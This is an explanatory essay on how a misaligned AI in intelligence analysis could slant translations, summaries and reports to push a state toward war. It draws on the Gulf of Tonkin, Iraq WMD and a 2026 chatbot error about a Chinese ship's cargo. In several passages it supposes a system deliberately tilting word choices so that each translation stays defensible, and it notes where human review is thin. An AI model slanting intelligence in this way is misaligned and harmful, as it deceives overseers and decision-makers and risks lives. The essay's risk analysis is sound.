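# How a misaligned AI embedded in intelligence analysis could steer war decisions

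## How raw reports become the intelligence a leader acts on

Intelligence analysis turns secret and public information about other countries into judgments a government can use. In the United States, 18 organizations share this work. The best known are the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which runs human spies, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. Several people translate and check the raw reports, combine them with other material, and rewrite them as a short assessment for the president, who almost never reads the originals. Mistakes in this process can contribute to war, as when faulty intelligence helped bring the United States into a wider war in Vietnam in 1964 and into Iraq in 2003.

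AI systems now do some of that translating, combining and rewriting. AI safety researchers worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, whether or not it hides them. Whether such a system could push a state toward war depends a good deal on who in the agencies routinely handles a report on its way to the leader, and who would notice if the report changed.

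### From a source to a leader's desk

Raw reporting consists of single intercepts, source reports or images that nobody has yet assessed. Finished intelligence is the assessed product, written for a decision-maker. The agencies' public guide, *How The IC Works*, lists six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. Officials set the questions during planning, so the eventual reader has some influence over what is collected.

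Suppose a clerk in a foreign defense ministry tells a CIA officer, in the clerk's own language, that missile crews left their barracks on Tuesday. The clerk heard this from a driver. This is human intelligence, or HUMINT. If the NSA had picked up the same news from a radio message, it would be signals intelligence, or SIGINT. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, says in a guide for officials that HUMINT is the only kind of intelligence in which the collector talks to the source and controls the topic. The officer probably asked about missiles, though the clerk might have had more to say about something else.

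The next step is processing. A linguist or a translation program puts the clerk's words into English, and someone arranges them in a standard form with enough context for a reader new to the subject to follow. The clerk may have used a verb that can mean "left", "went home" or "deployed", but the English report will use only one of these. It will usually also leave out any hesitation in the clerk's voice.

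A collection management officer then judges whether the report is fit to send out. The CIA's job announcement *Collection Management Officer* (2019) calls for reporting that is accurate, clear and concise and that protects the source. These demands conflict, because keeping the clerk safe means omitting the clerk's name and giving only a phrase or two about access and past reliability. Analysts elsewhere must then weigh a source they cannot identify. Whether the report keeps the words "heard from a driver" depends on how careful the writer was.

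The analyst who covers that country finds the report in a reading file. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes software that searched the agencies' databases every day and built such a file for each analyst. Analysts were unlikely to read anything the search missed. The analyst then combines reports from different sources into one assessment, a step called fusion, which gives the clerk's remark most of its weight. A satellite image shows empty parking bays at the barracks, and an officer on an intercepted line mentions a convoy. Each item is weak evidence alone, but together they look like a deployment. They may well be one, but if the officer had also been talking to the driver, the intercept may not independently confirm the clerk's remark.

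The analyst then writes the paper. The CIA's training school teaches new analysts to put the "bottom line up front", so the judgment comes first, followed by a summary of the evidence.

Supervisors read the draft before it leaves the agency, though not always closely. According to ODNI's guide for officials, analysts rarely work alone, and peers and senior colleagues review what they write. But the Senate committee, whose staff interviewed more than 200 people and reviewed over 30,000 pages, found that the manager who approved a paper often had not looked at the raw reporting behind it. Former managers told the staff that they checked a new analyst's work carefully but often edited a well-established analyst's paper without reviewing its substance. If no other agency had coordinated on the paper, one person's view could reach the president before any equally expert colleague had read it,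 and the committee found that this had happened a number of times. That account is more than twenty years old, and the agencies have since adopted the standards described below, but there are probably still too many papers for too few managers.

The best-known finished product is the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles for the president each morning. The WMD Commission, the presidential commission that studied the Iraq intelligence failure, criticized this format in its *Case Study*. It said the articles are so short that they have little room to explain doubts, and the headlines have none. It also said that a run of daily articles on one topic gives the impression of mounting confirmation, even when they all go back to the same source. So the clerk's remark may reach the president as a headline about missile units deploying, three mornings in a row, with no mention of the driver.

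For the largest questions, the agencies write a joint formal assessment called a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). The National Intelligence Council, an interagency staff, picks an officer to run it. The officer sets out the questions, obtains a draft and sends it to the agencies. Their experts then meet and argue over the text, and an agency that loses the argument can record its dissent in a footnote. Normally outside experts then read the result, and the heads of the agencies approve it, typically on the day they receive it. The key judgments, a short list of conclusions at the front, are often the only part a leader reads. The council's vice chairman told the Senate committee that an estimate usually took three to six months, but during the Suez crisis of 1956 the agencies drafted one in about half an hour and cleared it within a few hours.

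Most of the council's output is smaller and quicker than that. Gregory Treverton, in *Why the director of national intelligence needs more than political loyalty* (2026), recalls that in his last year as the council's chair it produced some 700 analyses, about 400 of which answered questions from the national security adviser or a deputy. He also writes that it is no longer clear whether the president's regular briefings take place. The council has also been short of staff. Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026) reports that the CIA has been reluctant to lend it people, which disrupts strategic analysis for the White House and Congress. The council borrows its deputy officers from the agencies, especially the CIA, so a shortage of them weakens the meetings at which agencies contest each other's drafts.

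### The Gulf of Tonkin and Iraq

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the USS *Maddox*, an American destroyer collecting SIGINT in the Gulf of Tonkin. On the night of 4 August the *Maddox* and a second destroyer reported another attack, but none had taken place. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the ships spent about three hours in bad weather maneuvering and firing at false contacts. Their commander, Captain John Herrick, radioed that many of the contacts looked doubtful and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action, though his later message called the original ambush genuine. SIGINT convinced officials in Washington that the attack was real, above all a supposed North Vietnamese battle report that the NSA had made by combining two unrelated messages into one translation. President Lyndon Johnson announced retaliation on television that evening, and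 carrier aircraft bombed North Vietnam on 5 August. Two days later Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which let the president use force without further approval from Congress. The NSA historian Robert Hanyok later reviewed the intercepts and found, in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* (declassified in 2005), that the NSA's summary reports had left out nearly 90 percent of the relevant SIGINT. He thought it difficult to imagine the air strikes happening without the SIGINT that the reports did include.

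In 2002, several senators pressed for an intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons so that Congress would have it while debating whether to authorize force. The agencies took nineteen days from instruction to approval and did not consult outside experts. In the estimate, completed that October, they judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program and could build a bomb by the end of the decade, that it had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them, and that it probably held up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. Congress voted for force the same month. Secretary of State Colin Powell used the same body of intelligence to argue the case at the United Nations in February 2003, weeks before the war began. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no evidence of a revived nuclear program, no biological stockpiles or mobile plants, and no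 substantial chemical stocks. The Senate committee concluded that most of the estimate's major key judgments either overstated the underlying reporting or had no support in it. The WMD Commission found failings at every stage, including the vetting of a fabricator code-named Curveball, who supplied nearly all the information on the mobile plants.

### Directive 203

Congress responded to the September 2001 attacks and the Iraq estimate with a 2004 law that, among other things, required ODNI to make someone responsible for the objectivity and quality of finished intelligence. According to a Belfer Center report (2024), that law led to Intelligence Community Directive 203, which dates from 2007 and sets the rules for analysis across all the agencies.

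The current version of ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015, later amended) requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, including each source's access, motives and possible deception. They must separate the reporting from their own assumptions and conclusions, and explain what would follow if an important assumption were wrong. They must also assess plausible alternative explanations. That last rule might have helped with the aluminum tubes that Iraq tried to buy before the war. Most agencies read the tubes as a sign of uranium enrichment because they could be used in centrifuges. But the WMD Commission points out that they had the same dimensions and material as the tubes in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

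The directive also fixes the meaning of probability words. Analysts choose one of two sets of terms, and ODNI strongly discourages mixing them.

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
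| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Some of these bands are wide. "Likely", for example, covers 55 to 80 percent. Near a boundary, a shift of a point or two changes "roughly even chance" to "likely" without any new evidence that a reviewer could ask about.

Confidence is separate from probability and refers to the quality of the information behind a judgment. In ODNI's guide, low confidence means that the information is scant, questionable or fragmented. An analyst whose only source is the clerk might judge a missile deployment very likely but have low confidence in that judgment. To avoid confusion, the directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. According to research from the National Intelligence University, the Iraq estimate contained confidence terms that its drafters had not explained.

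Outsiders can't easily tell how closely analysts follow the directive. In The Cipher Brief, a writer who has drafted and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used its probability framework. Analysts wrote "likely" and "unlikely" without the framework's percentages in mind, and much of the best work reached officials in an email or a phone call. This is one person's recollection, and ODNI also has evaluators who grade finished products against the standards and an ombuds who hears analysts' complaints in confidence. But a grade will often come too late to affect the decision that the product informed.

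ODNI's directive *Artificial Intelligence* leaves analytic bias to Directive 203 and its implementing guidance, so AI-assisted assessments fall under rules that ODNI wrote with human analysts in mind. One rule requires analysts to be aware of their own assumptions and reasoning, which is already difficult and becomes harder when a tool does part of the reasoning.

### Error, slant and language models

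Many of the tools that now translate, summarize and draft are language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next word, and it writes by predicting one word after another. Developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, and they can connect it to databases so that it works from real documents. These steps make its statements right much of the time, but it still writes by choosing words that fit the text so far, so it can produce a false sentence that reads as well as a true one.

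A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. It is as grammatical and sounds as assured as the true sentences around it, so the reader can't detect it from the writing. The directive's vocabulary doesn't help, since a model may write "likely" because assessments often use the word in that place, without having estimated a probability of 55 to 80 percent.

Slant, unlike random error, is a consistent tilt in what an output selects, says or stresses. Suppose a program translates a hundred messages containing the clerk's ambiguous verb. If it picks a wrong meaning at random, some reports will sound too alarming and others too calm, and an analyst who reads them all may notice the inconsistency. If it writes "deployed" every time, each translation is defensible, but together they describe a mobilization.

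Such a slant can arise without any hidden purpose. Sycophantic slant favors what the reader seems to want or already believes. A built-in leaning comes from training data or methods and serves neither the reader nor any aim of the system. Strategic slant requires a misaligned system, because the system produces it on purpose to serve an aim of its own.

People slant intelligence too, and their motives can be hard to determine afterwards. Hanyok found that administration officials received only the SIGINT that supported the claim of an attack on 4 August, but he saw no conspiracy or manufactured evidence. In his account, the individuals responsible wanted to back up the Navy's report. The National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* (2005) adds that senior officials did not know about the gaps in the intelligence. The Naval Institute's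 account accuses Defense Secretary Robert McNamara of deliberately distorting the evidence, but its clearest proof of deception concerns his denials about secret South Vietnamese raids on the North, not the intercepts.

Some of the misleading material in the NSA's summaries consisted of fragments of real intercepts, which someone had taken out of context and inserted without citing the original reports. A reviewer who checked only whether each fragment was authentic would have passed them all, and Hanyok needed extensive research to trace their sources.

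## AI tools in intelligence agencies, and a false report in 2026

US intelligence agencies disclose little about the AI tools their analysts use. Most of the public information comes from officials' speeches and reporters' accounts, which often don't distinguish what a tool does now from what someone hopes it will do. AI already searches, combines and formats some intelligence. The CIA plans to use it routinely to draft key judgments but does not yet do so.

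### The CIA's AI "coworkers"

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, described the agency's use of AI in a speech on 9 April 2026 to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with technology and national security. He said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*.

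Both facts are hard to interpret. A project could be a tool that hundreds of analysts use every day or a trial that two people abandoned after a month. "Intelligence report" could mean a raw report from the field, in which case the AI probably put a source's information into the standard form, or finished intelligence, in which case the AI helped to state a judgment. Ellis apparently didn't specify which, or explain how much of the text a person rewrote.

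Ellis said that in the coming years the CIA wants to put AI "coworkers" into the software its analysts already use. These would help sort incoming material, flag trends for a person to look into, draft key judgments, edit for clarity and check drafts against the agency's tradecraft standards. Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. People would stay involved, and Ellis said the coworkers "won't do the thinking for our analysts".

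That assurance is hard to reconcile with using AI to draft key judgments. An analyst who writes them from scratch has to decide what the evidence shows, which conclusion comes first and what to leave out, while one who receives a draft may only ask whether anything in it looks wrong. Even an excellent draft already reflects some of those decisions before the analyst reads it.

Checking drafts against standards looks like a safer use, and it could help managers with too many papers to review. From the draft alone, a program could easily spot a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, which Directive 203 forbids. To judge whether the draft overstates the evidence, it would also need the raw reports, and it would have to read them better than the drafter did. If the same model had written the draft, it might well repeat its own misreading.

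The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said in mid-2026 that the agency couldn't wait for a risk-free approach to AI because none exists, as DiMolfetta reported in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (2026). Ellis wants to buy from several AI companies so that no single company can limit what the agency does. Using several models could improve accuracy if analysts put the same question to more than one and looked into the disagreements. But the agency would also have more systems to test, and a slant found in one model may be absent or reversed in another.

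### The NSA and the military

The NSA has said less. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief said work that takes days or weeks will go "much faster". The first uses may have more to do with hackers than with foreign armies, since the speaker runs cybersecurity. But a tool that sifts intercepts determines which ones an analyst never sees, and the intercepts missing from the NSA's Gulf of Tonkin summaries show how much such omissions can matter.

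The armed forces have gone further with AI than the CIA or the NSA, at least in public. Their best-known tool is the Maven Smart System, which US Central Command has used in the war with Iran. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program of the 2010s. Google built software for the program to help analysts review huge amounts of video, but withdrew in 2018 after employees objected, and the data company Palantir took over. In 2024 Palantir announced an Army contract worth up to nearly $100 million over five years to improve the system.

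Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Maven as a collection of components that together propose targets, match weapons to them and assess the damage. Some components are specialized models, such as those that find objects in satellite images. To propose a target, Maven compares open material, which might include social media posts about troop movements, with closed sources such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases. This is fusion, but it produces a list of targets rather than an assessment for the president.

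Claude, Anthropic's language model, came late to this system and has a smaller part in it than many headlines suggested. Maven could already combine data and assess damage before language models existed. Defense One, which relies here on Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, concludes that Claude doesn't recommend targets directly. It helps the other components work together and gives the human operator a simpler way to use them. (The White House has since ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products, so another model may now do this job.)

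A model used only as an interface can still affect the result. Suppose a planner asks in ordinary English for active missile sites near a port, and the model turns the request into a database search. If the search also returns sites that closed years ago, the list will be wrong even if each record is accurate. The planner would have to know the area well or read the search query to notice.

Defense Department policy requires people to select all targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that AI can do in seconds what took planners hours or days. In Defense One's view, planners can no longer check the data fast enough to keep up. Not every failure comes from AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a *Los Angeles Times* report that investigators traced a strike on an Iranian school to an analyst's overlooked note and systems that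 didn't share information.

Maven is also becoming permanent. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered its transfer to the Pentagon's chief AI office. Maven is to become a "program of record", which gives it a steadier place in the defense budget.

General-purpose chatbots are harder for outsiders to track than Maven, which is one system with an owner and roughly known parts. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy and promised to "unleash experimentation" and remove bureaucratic barriers. The goal, according to the accompanying memo, which CNN quoted and the Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* repeats, is to give leading AI models to all three million of the department's civilian and military personnel, at every level of classification. Several officials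 told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools, under different orders and safety standards.

Under such a policy, AI can take over an analytic task without anyone deciding that it should. An analyst on a deadline can use a chatbot to identify, combine or write, and a supervisor may not find out. A list of official projects, even one with 300 entries, would therefore miss some uses of AI in intelligence work.

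Much less is public about other countries. Defense One says that the Israeli military has an even larger gap between the speed of its targeting and its ability to verify targets, but gives no figures. American officials defend their haste by citing fears that China could get ahead. Ellis said that the CIA had doubled its intelligence reporting on foreign technology, partly to follow China's use of AI. The CIA presumably knows a good deal about how Chinese analysts use AI, but Ellis gave no details.

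### The Chinese ship

The clearest public example of AI going wrong in this kind of work dates from the spring of 2026, during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported it for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report had circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to intercept the ship before officials discovered that the report was false.

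According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the false report began when an analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's commando forces, entered intelligence about the ship's cargo list into a chatbot. Ynet says the intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst in that branch.

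Nobody has published the analyst's question, but its wording could have affected the answer. Asking "Could this cargo be for a nuclear program?" instead of "What is this cargo?" would encourage a yes, especially since many industrial goods could be used in such a program, as Iraq's aluminum tubes could have been.

The chatbot then combined open sources with secret SIGINT from government databases and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. CNN couldn't determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The use of secret intercepts suggests a government system, unless the analyst copied classified material into a commercial one, which would be a serious security breach. A government system wouldn't necessarily use a better model. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools may not be very different from commercial ones.

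The intercepts may have made the mistake more convincing. Perhaps they mentioned the ship, its owner or a port, but had nothing to do with the cargo. Once the chatbot had put them beside its guess about the cargo, a reader could easily have taken them as confirmation. The intercepts' contents remain secret, so this is only one possibility.

News accounts disagree about who made the error. The summary of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says the analyst misidentified the material, but the article itself, from the news agency AFP, says the chatbot did. The CNN text, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), settles the matter by stating that the analyst's chatbot "inaccurately identified the material" on board. The analyst believed the answer and sent it on.

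Before sending the finding, the analyst used AI again to format it as a standard intelligence report. This probably did as much damage as the original error. Military readers are used to trusting documents in this format, partly because it normally means trained people have worked on the contents, but here a program could supply it in seconds. If the chatbot's first answer included any caveats, the rewriting may also have removed them.

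None of the accounts mentions anyone else reading the report before it circulated, though someone may have. But Special Operations Command is a military command, not one of the 18 intelligence organizations, and a quick report from one of its analysts wouldn't normally go through the interagency debate that an NIE gets. With a chatbot's help at two of the steps, a single analyst seems to have done the jobs that several people shared in the case of the clerk's remark about the missile crews.

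The military then acted on the report. Ynet attributes all the details of the preparations to CNN's four anonymous sources together, but the CNN passage that Raw Story and Slashdot reprint is more careful:

| CNN's account | Sources |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding party |
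| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo. (The Jerusalem Post credits an analyst with this discovery, apparently after misreading CNN's sentence.) If officials learned of the AI only then, the report presumably had no clear label disclosing its use, or its readers had overlooked one.

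It isn't clear from the accounts why the officials went back to the evidence. If a rule requires someone to do so before troops board a foreign ship, the military has a check that worked, though very late. But if they looked only because one officer felt uneasy, the next false report may get through. Doubts don't always stop an operation either, as Captain Herrick's didn't in 1964.

Officials have neither confirmed nor denied the story. Raw Story reports that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific declined to comment to CNN, while Ynet reports that they didn't respond. Central Command, which is responsible for US forces in the Middle East, didn't immediately respond to AFP. No public inquiry appears to have followed.

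Four sources make it likely that the military planned an interception and called it off because of a bad report. CNN presumably knows who they are, and some of what they described, such as aircraft in flight, would be hard to get wrong. But they may not be independent, since four people who attended the same briefing would give matching accounts. People "familiar with" an episode may not have seen the chatbot's answer, and those who worked on the operation might prefer to blame a machine.

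The two strongest claims are the least supported, because both come from one person. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying, so "entirely false" depends on that person's word. "Almost started a war" is the same person's opinion, and it assumes China would have responded to a boarding with force, when it might have protested furiously and demanded compensation instead. The report as it circulated and a record of the analyst's exchange with the chatbot would answer most of the open questions. A government system would probably have kept such a record.

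Chinese commentators took the story as an argument for cooperation. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who wants the two countries to set up ways to stop a technical failure from becoming a security crisis. Shen thinks they could do this without sharing algorithms or military models. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommends the traditional practice of checking information against several sources. This is good advice, but the chatbot had already drawn on several sources, so its answer may have looked as if it had been checked this way. A reviewer would have had to check the cargo using a source the chatbot hadn't handled, such as the original manifest or a person at the port where the ship had loaded.

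Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the chatbot had any aim of its own. The technology site Ars Technica called the episode a hallucination, which is the simplest explanation, though outsiders could not easily distinguish that from a misreading of a vague manifest. CNN contrasted the incident with technology executives' warnings about AI "going out of control" and presented people acting on false information as the more immediate danger. The two dangers overlap because a misaligned system could also give an analyst false information to pass on.

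One wrong answer can't show whether the chatbot was slanted. Testers would have to give it many manifests, most of them harmless, and see whether it mistook ordinary cargo for weapons parts more often than it missed real weapons parts. They would also need to vary the wording of the question to distinguish a chatbot that raises the alarm only when an analyst seems to expect it from one that raises it however the question is worded.

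## Translating and interpreting intercepted messages

The chatbot that misread the Chinese ship's cargo had access to secret intercepts. Someone has to translate a foreign intercept into English before most readers can use it, and an error in the translation carries over into everything later written from it.

The work begins with transcription, writing down what the sender said or keyed. In 1964 American operators typed North Vietnamese Morse code as they heard it, and codebreakers then wrote the Vietnamese words beneath the enciphered groups. For phone calls and voice radio, a linguist types out the words from a recording. The next step is a full translation or only a gist, a short account of what the message says. Analysts may add a comment explaining who the sender is or what the message probably means.

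A gist can leave out much of a message. On 4 August 1964 the US Navy's listening station at San Miguel, in the Philippines, reported in a gist that a North Vietnamese boat had told a shore post about an enemy aircraft falling into the sea. The gist left out that the witnesses were an unnamed "they", that the opening words were apparently garbled, and that the message ended with an order to pass the news on. These details appear in the full translation, which San Miguel sent four days later.

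### The Tonkin translations

The alarm on 4 August began with one intercepted order. A Marine listening post at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, sent a Critic, the most urgent SIGINT alert, warning of a possible operation against the American destroyers that night. In a follow-up report, the post said that three boats had orders to "make ready for military operations". But as Hanyok shows, there was no target or description of the operation in the intercept, and Phu Bai had picked up only the first part of the message. The Vietnamese phrase translated as "military operations", *hanh quan*, can also mean a long march or movement, which for a boat could be a voyage.

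San Miguel translated the same order as an instruction to refuel a boat. It gave its report a priority two levels lower, so the report came out about two hours after the destroyers had stopped firing. The boats that Phu Bai had named spent the night on salvage work. Captain Herrick could not have known that the attack was Phu Bai's interpretation, and he told other commands that he had information of an imminent attack.

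Louis Giles, then the NSA's director of policy and records, defended the alert in the agency's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He called Phu Bai's assumption prudent after the real attack two days earlier, and argued that most commanders would rather get a false warning than none. That is a good reason to alert a ship, but not to treat the alert as evidence afterwards, as officials in Washington did.

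They relied even more on a later translation about losses. San Miguel's version read "we sacrificed two comrades but all are brave". The NSA's version, issued the same day, read "we sacrificed two ships and all the rest are okay". Hanyok thinks the comrades were probably casualties of the real fight on 2 August. The Vietnamese for "comrade" is *dong chi*, and the usual word for a boat is *tau*. In *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006), he writes that no reasonable translator could get one from the other.

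The difference affected the decision to bomb. Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the US commander in the Pacific, had doubted the attack partly because of the "comrades" version. When he received the NSA's version, he told the Pentagon by phone that it "pins it down better than anything so far". (McNamara said in 1968 that he would have reached the same conclusion without the SIGINT.)

The NSA had made this same translation by combining two messages that San Miguel intercepted about four minutes apart. The message about the comrades also described shooting at two planes, which fits North Vietnam's claims about 2 August. The other described aircraft falling into the sea and an enemy ship that was perhaps damaged. Hanyok believes its authors had watched American flares and gunfire from a distance that night. Joined by a few linking words, the two messages read like one report on a battle that had just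 ended.

Two details count against that reading. The message about falling aircraft had its own file number, so it was a separate message. The North Vietnamese had logged the other message for sending barely an hour after the destroyers opened fire. Someone first had to write it, encipher it and probably relay it through another station, so it may well have been written before the supposed battle. Giles accepts that the NSA combined two reports and that the combined text concerned 2 August.

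Hanyok found two more changes of wording in the NSA's summaries:

| Subject | Wording that reached officials | San Miguel's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Order to boats | "make ready for military operations" | supply fuel to a torpedo boat |
| Losses | "two ships" | "two comrades" |
| Aircraft near a merchant ship | "two bombers" | two single-propeller planes |
| Contact with the enemy | "had met the enemy" | what to do "when" they meet the enemy |

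The propeller planes were probably American. All four changes made North Vietnam look more aggressive, but four cases are too few to show how the NSA's linguists usually translated. Hanyok was looking for mistakes that supported the false report of an attack, so he might have passed over one that made a message sound calmer. A linguist who was there recalled arguments about putting the Vietnamese "into suitable English" but no pressure to change words.

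### Why the errors were hard to catch

Few people could have corrected the English translations. Giles says the NSA had only a few trained Vietnamese linguists, and according to Hanyok, some of those on the crisis team were barely a year or two out of language school. They weren't sure which fight the message about losses described. They chose 4 August because the time of the intercept matched, a decision Hanyok calls an analytic "coin toss".

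Listening stations also normally sent the Vietnamese text separately from the English report, in a supplement that followed 15 to 45 minutes later and went only to a small group of offices that produced SIGINT. A general or a cabinet secretary therefore had no Vietnamese to show to another linguist. President Johnson did hear about the disputed word, and wrote in his memoirs that experts had told him "two comrades" could mean two boats or two men. Giles takes this as proof that the NSA was open about its uncertainty. Hanyok replies that the experts could have settled the matter by reading the intercept, and that in Johnson's account they did not do so.

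Historians can only guess at the wording that an American linguist translated as "two ships", because the decrypted Vietnamese is missing from the NSA's archive, along with a San Miguel translation of it. Giles points out that other translations from the period are missing too, and that the rules let the agency destroy raw intercepts after issuing a final report. Hanyok answers that the missing items were numbered reports and their supplements, not raw intercepts, and that the reports filed on either side of them still have their supplements. The loss of these documents looks suspicious, but it doesn't show that anyone removed them.

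The errors eventually came to light because two stations had translated the same messages separately. If both had used the same translation program, they would probably have produced the same English, and Hanyok would have had no discrepancy to investigate.

### How well AI translates and transcribes

AI could have given the NSA of 1964 a second translation of every message within seconds, and probably a good one for widely written languages. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested products from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on 36 languages, using mostly medical and general sentences. Every system produced usable English from Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Persian, according to the study's automatic scores.

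Human raters compared sample translations from Microsoft's translator and Google's Gemini with correct English versions. An error counted as "critical" if it made a sentence incomprehensible or dangerously misleading. Results were much worse for some languages with little training text.

| Language | Critical errors | Usable sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0–2% | 95–100% |
| Lingala | 7% | 76–81% |
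| Tigrinya (Eritrean) | 7–11% | 66–85% |
| Dinka (Gemini only) | 38–60% | 19–33% |

The ranges cover differences between systems or between raters. Dinka, Lingala and Tigrinya are all spoken in regions with recent wars, but probably by few people in American intelligence agencies.

Some of the errors would be dangerous in an intelligence report, but they aren't slant, because they went in both directions. Gemini made a Dinka sentence more threatening when it turned the "killing action" of antiseptic soap into a statement that people "should be killed immediately". It made a sentence in Kanuri, a language of the Lake Chad region, less hostile when it reported that Turkey was sending ventilators to Spain. The original said that Turkey had seized them.

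The language models in this test were mostly small and cheap, and stronger models have come out since. An agency would still need to retest a tool after each update, because newer versions can be worse. Google's scores for translating Somali into English fell steeply between 2023 and 2025 and had recovered by 2026.

Slang and dialect are also hard to translate. In *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025), human checkers reviewed translations by five language models between standard Bangla and Sylheti, a related variety, and typically found invented or inconsistent content in 15 to 17 percent of them. Giving the models guidance about the dialect reduced this to about 13 percent. Guidance from someone who knows military jargon might similarly help models translate it.

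Invented text would matter less if models reliably flagged it. *Fact over Fiction* (Obeysekara and Jayatilleke, 2026) compared the confidence of eight systems translating Sinhala, a Sri Lankan language, with risk scores from a separate program that looks for invented text. The correlations ranged from –0.10 to –0.44, where –1 would mean that confidence always fell as risk rose and 0 that the two were unrelated. One reason the link isn't stronger is that a model can be confident because its sentence is ordinary English, whether or not the sentence follows the source. The risk scores are also imperfect, because the detector learned from artificial errors.

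The same experiment shows how much harder it is for a reviewer to spot a bad translation without the original. The detector ranked a corrupted translation as riskier than a sound one about 97 percent of the time when it had the Sinhala, but did no better than chance without it. *Fact over Fiction* also notes that spoken Sinhala often leaves out the subject of a sentence, and that a model may supply one because English needs it. If the speaker in an intercept doesn't say who fired, the model could make that up.

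A speech transcription program can invent a message where there was none. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used transcription model, gets about 2 percent of words wrong on clean English recordings, according to *AURA* (2026). But when it was given city noise with no speech, it wrote words 89 percent of the time. At its strongest setting, that paper's fix cut this to about 1 percent but raised errors on clean speech to over 4 percent. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a similar rate of 87 percent on non-speech audio and reduced it to 27 percent.

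Ordinary recordings give far lower rates. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier finding that about 1 percent of Whisper's transcripts contained unsupported content, more often in recordings with long pauses or weak voices. Military radio has plenty of both, so its rate could be higher, though none of these tests used it. Other models also produce unsupported text. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), several competing systems wrote text for 25 to 29 percent of noise-only files.

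Checking one transcription tool against another may help less than it seems to. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that developers have trained other models on Whisper's transcripts, which can pass on its faults. Two such models might then transcribe the same sentence that nobody spoke.

Human linguists can simply mark the parts of a message they are unsure of, as San Miguel's version of the refueling order did where two groups were apparently unreadable. A translation program could print such marks, or give both meanings of an uncertain word, but its developers have to build that in, and the next person to summarize the report has to keep the marks and alternative meanings.

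### One phrase, two defensible translations

Suppose an intercepted Vietnamese message tells boats 5 and 9 to make ready to *hanh quan* tonight. This could be translated as "prepare for military operations", which suggests an attack, or as "prepare to get under way", which could mean a trip to the repair yard. Without the rest of the message, a competent linguist could defend either translation.

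Suppose a program translates 40 such orders in a month. Experienced linguists who knew the boats and the recent traffic would translate 12 of them as "military operations", but the program uses that phrase for all 40. As with the clerk's ambiguous verb, no single translation is provably wrong, but 28 of the reports are more alarming than the linguists would have made them.

A built-in bias is enough to cause this. A program that always picks the most likely translation will write "operations" every time if the phrase means "operations" in 55 percent of its training texts and the rest of the order gives no clue. A misaligned program with the goal of making the navy look threatening could produce the same 40 reports.

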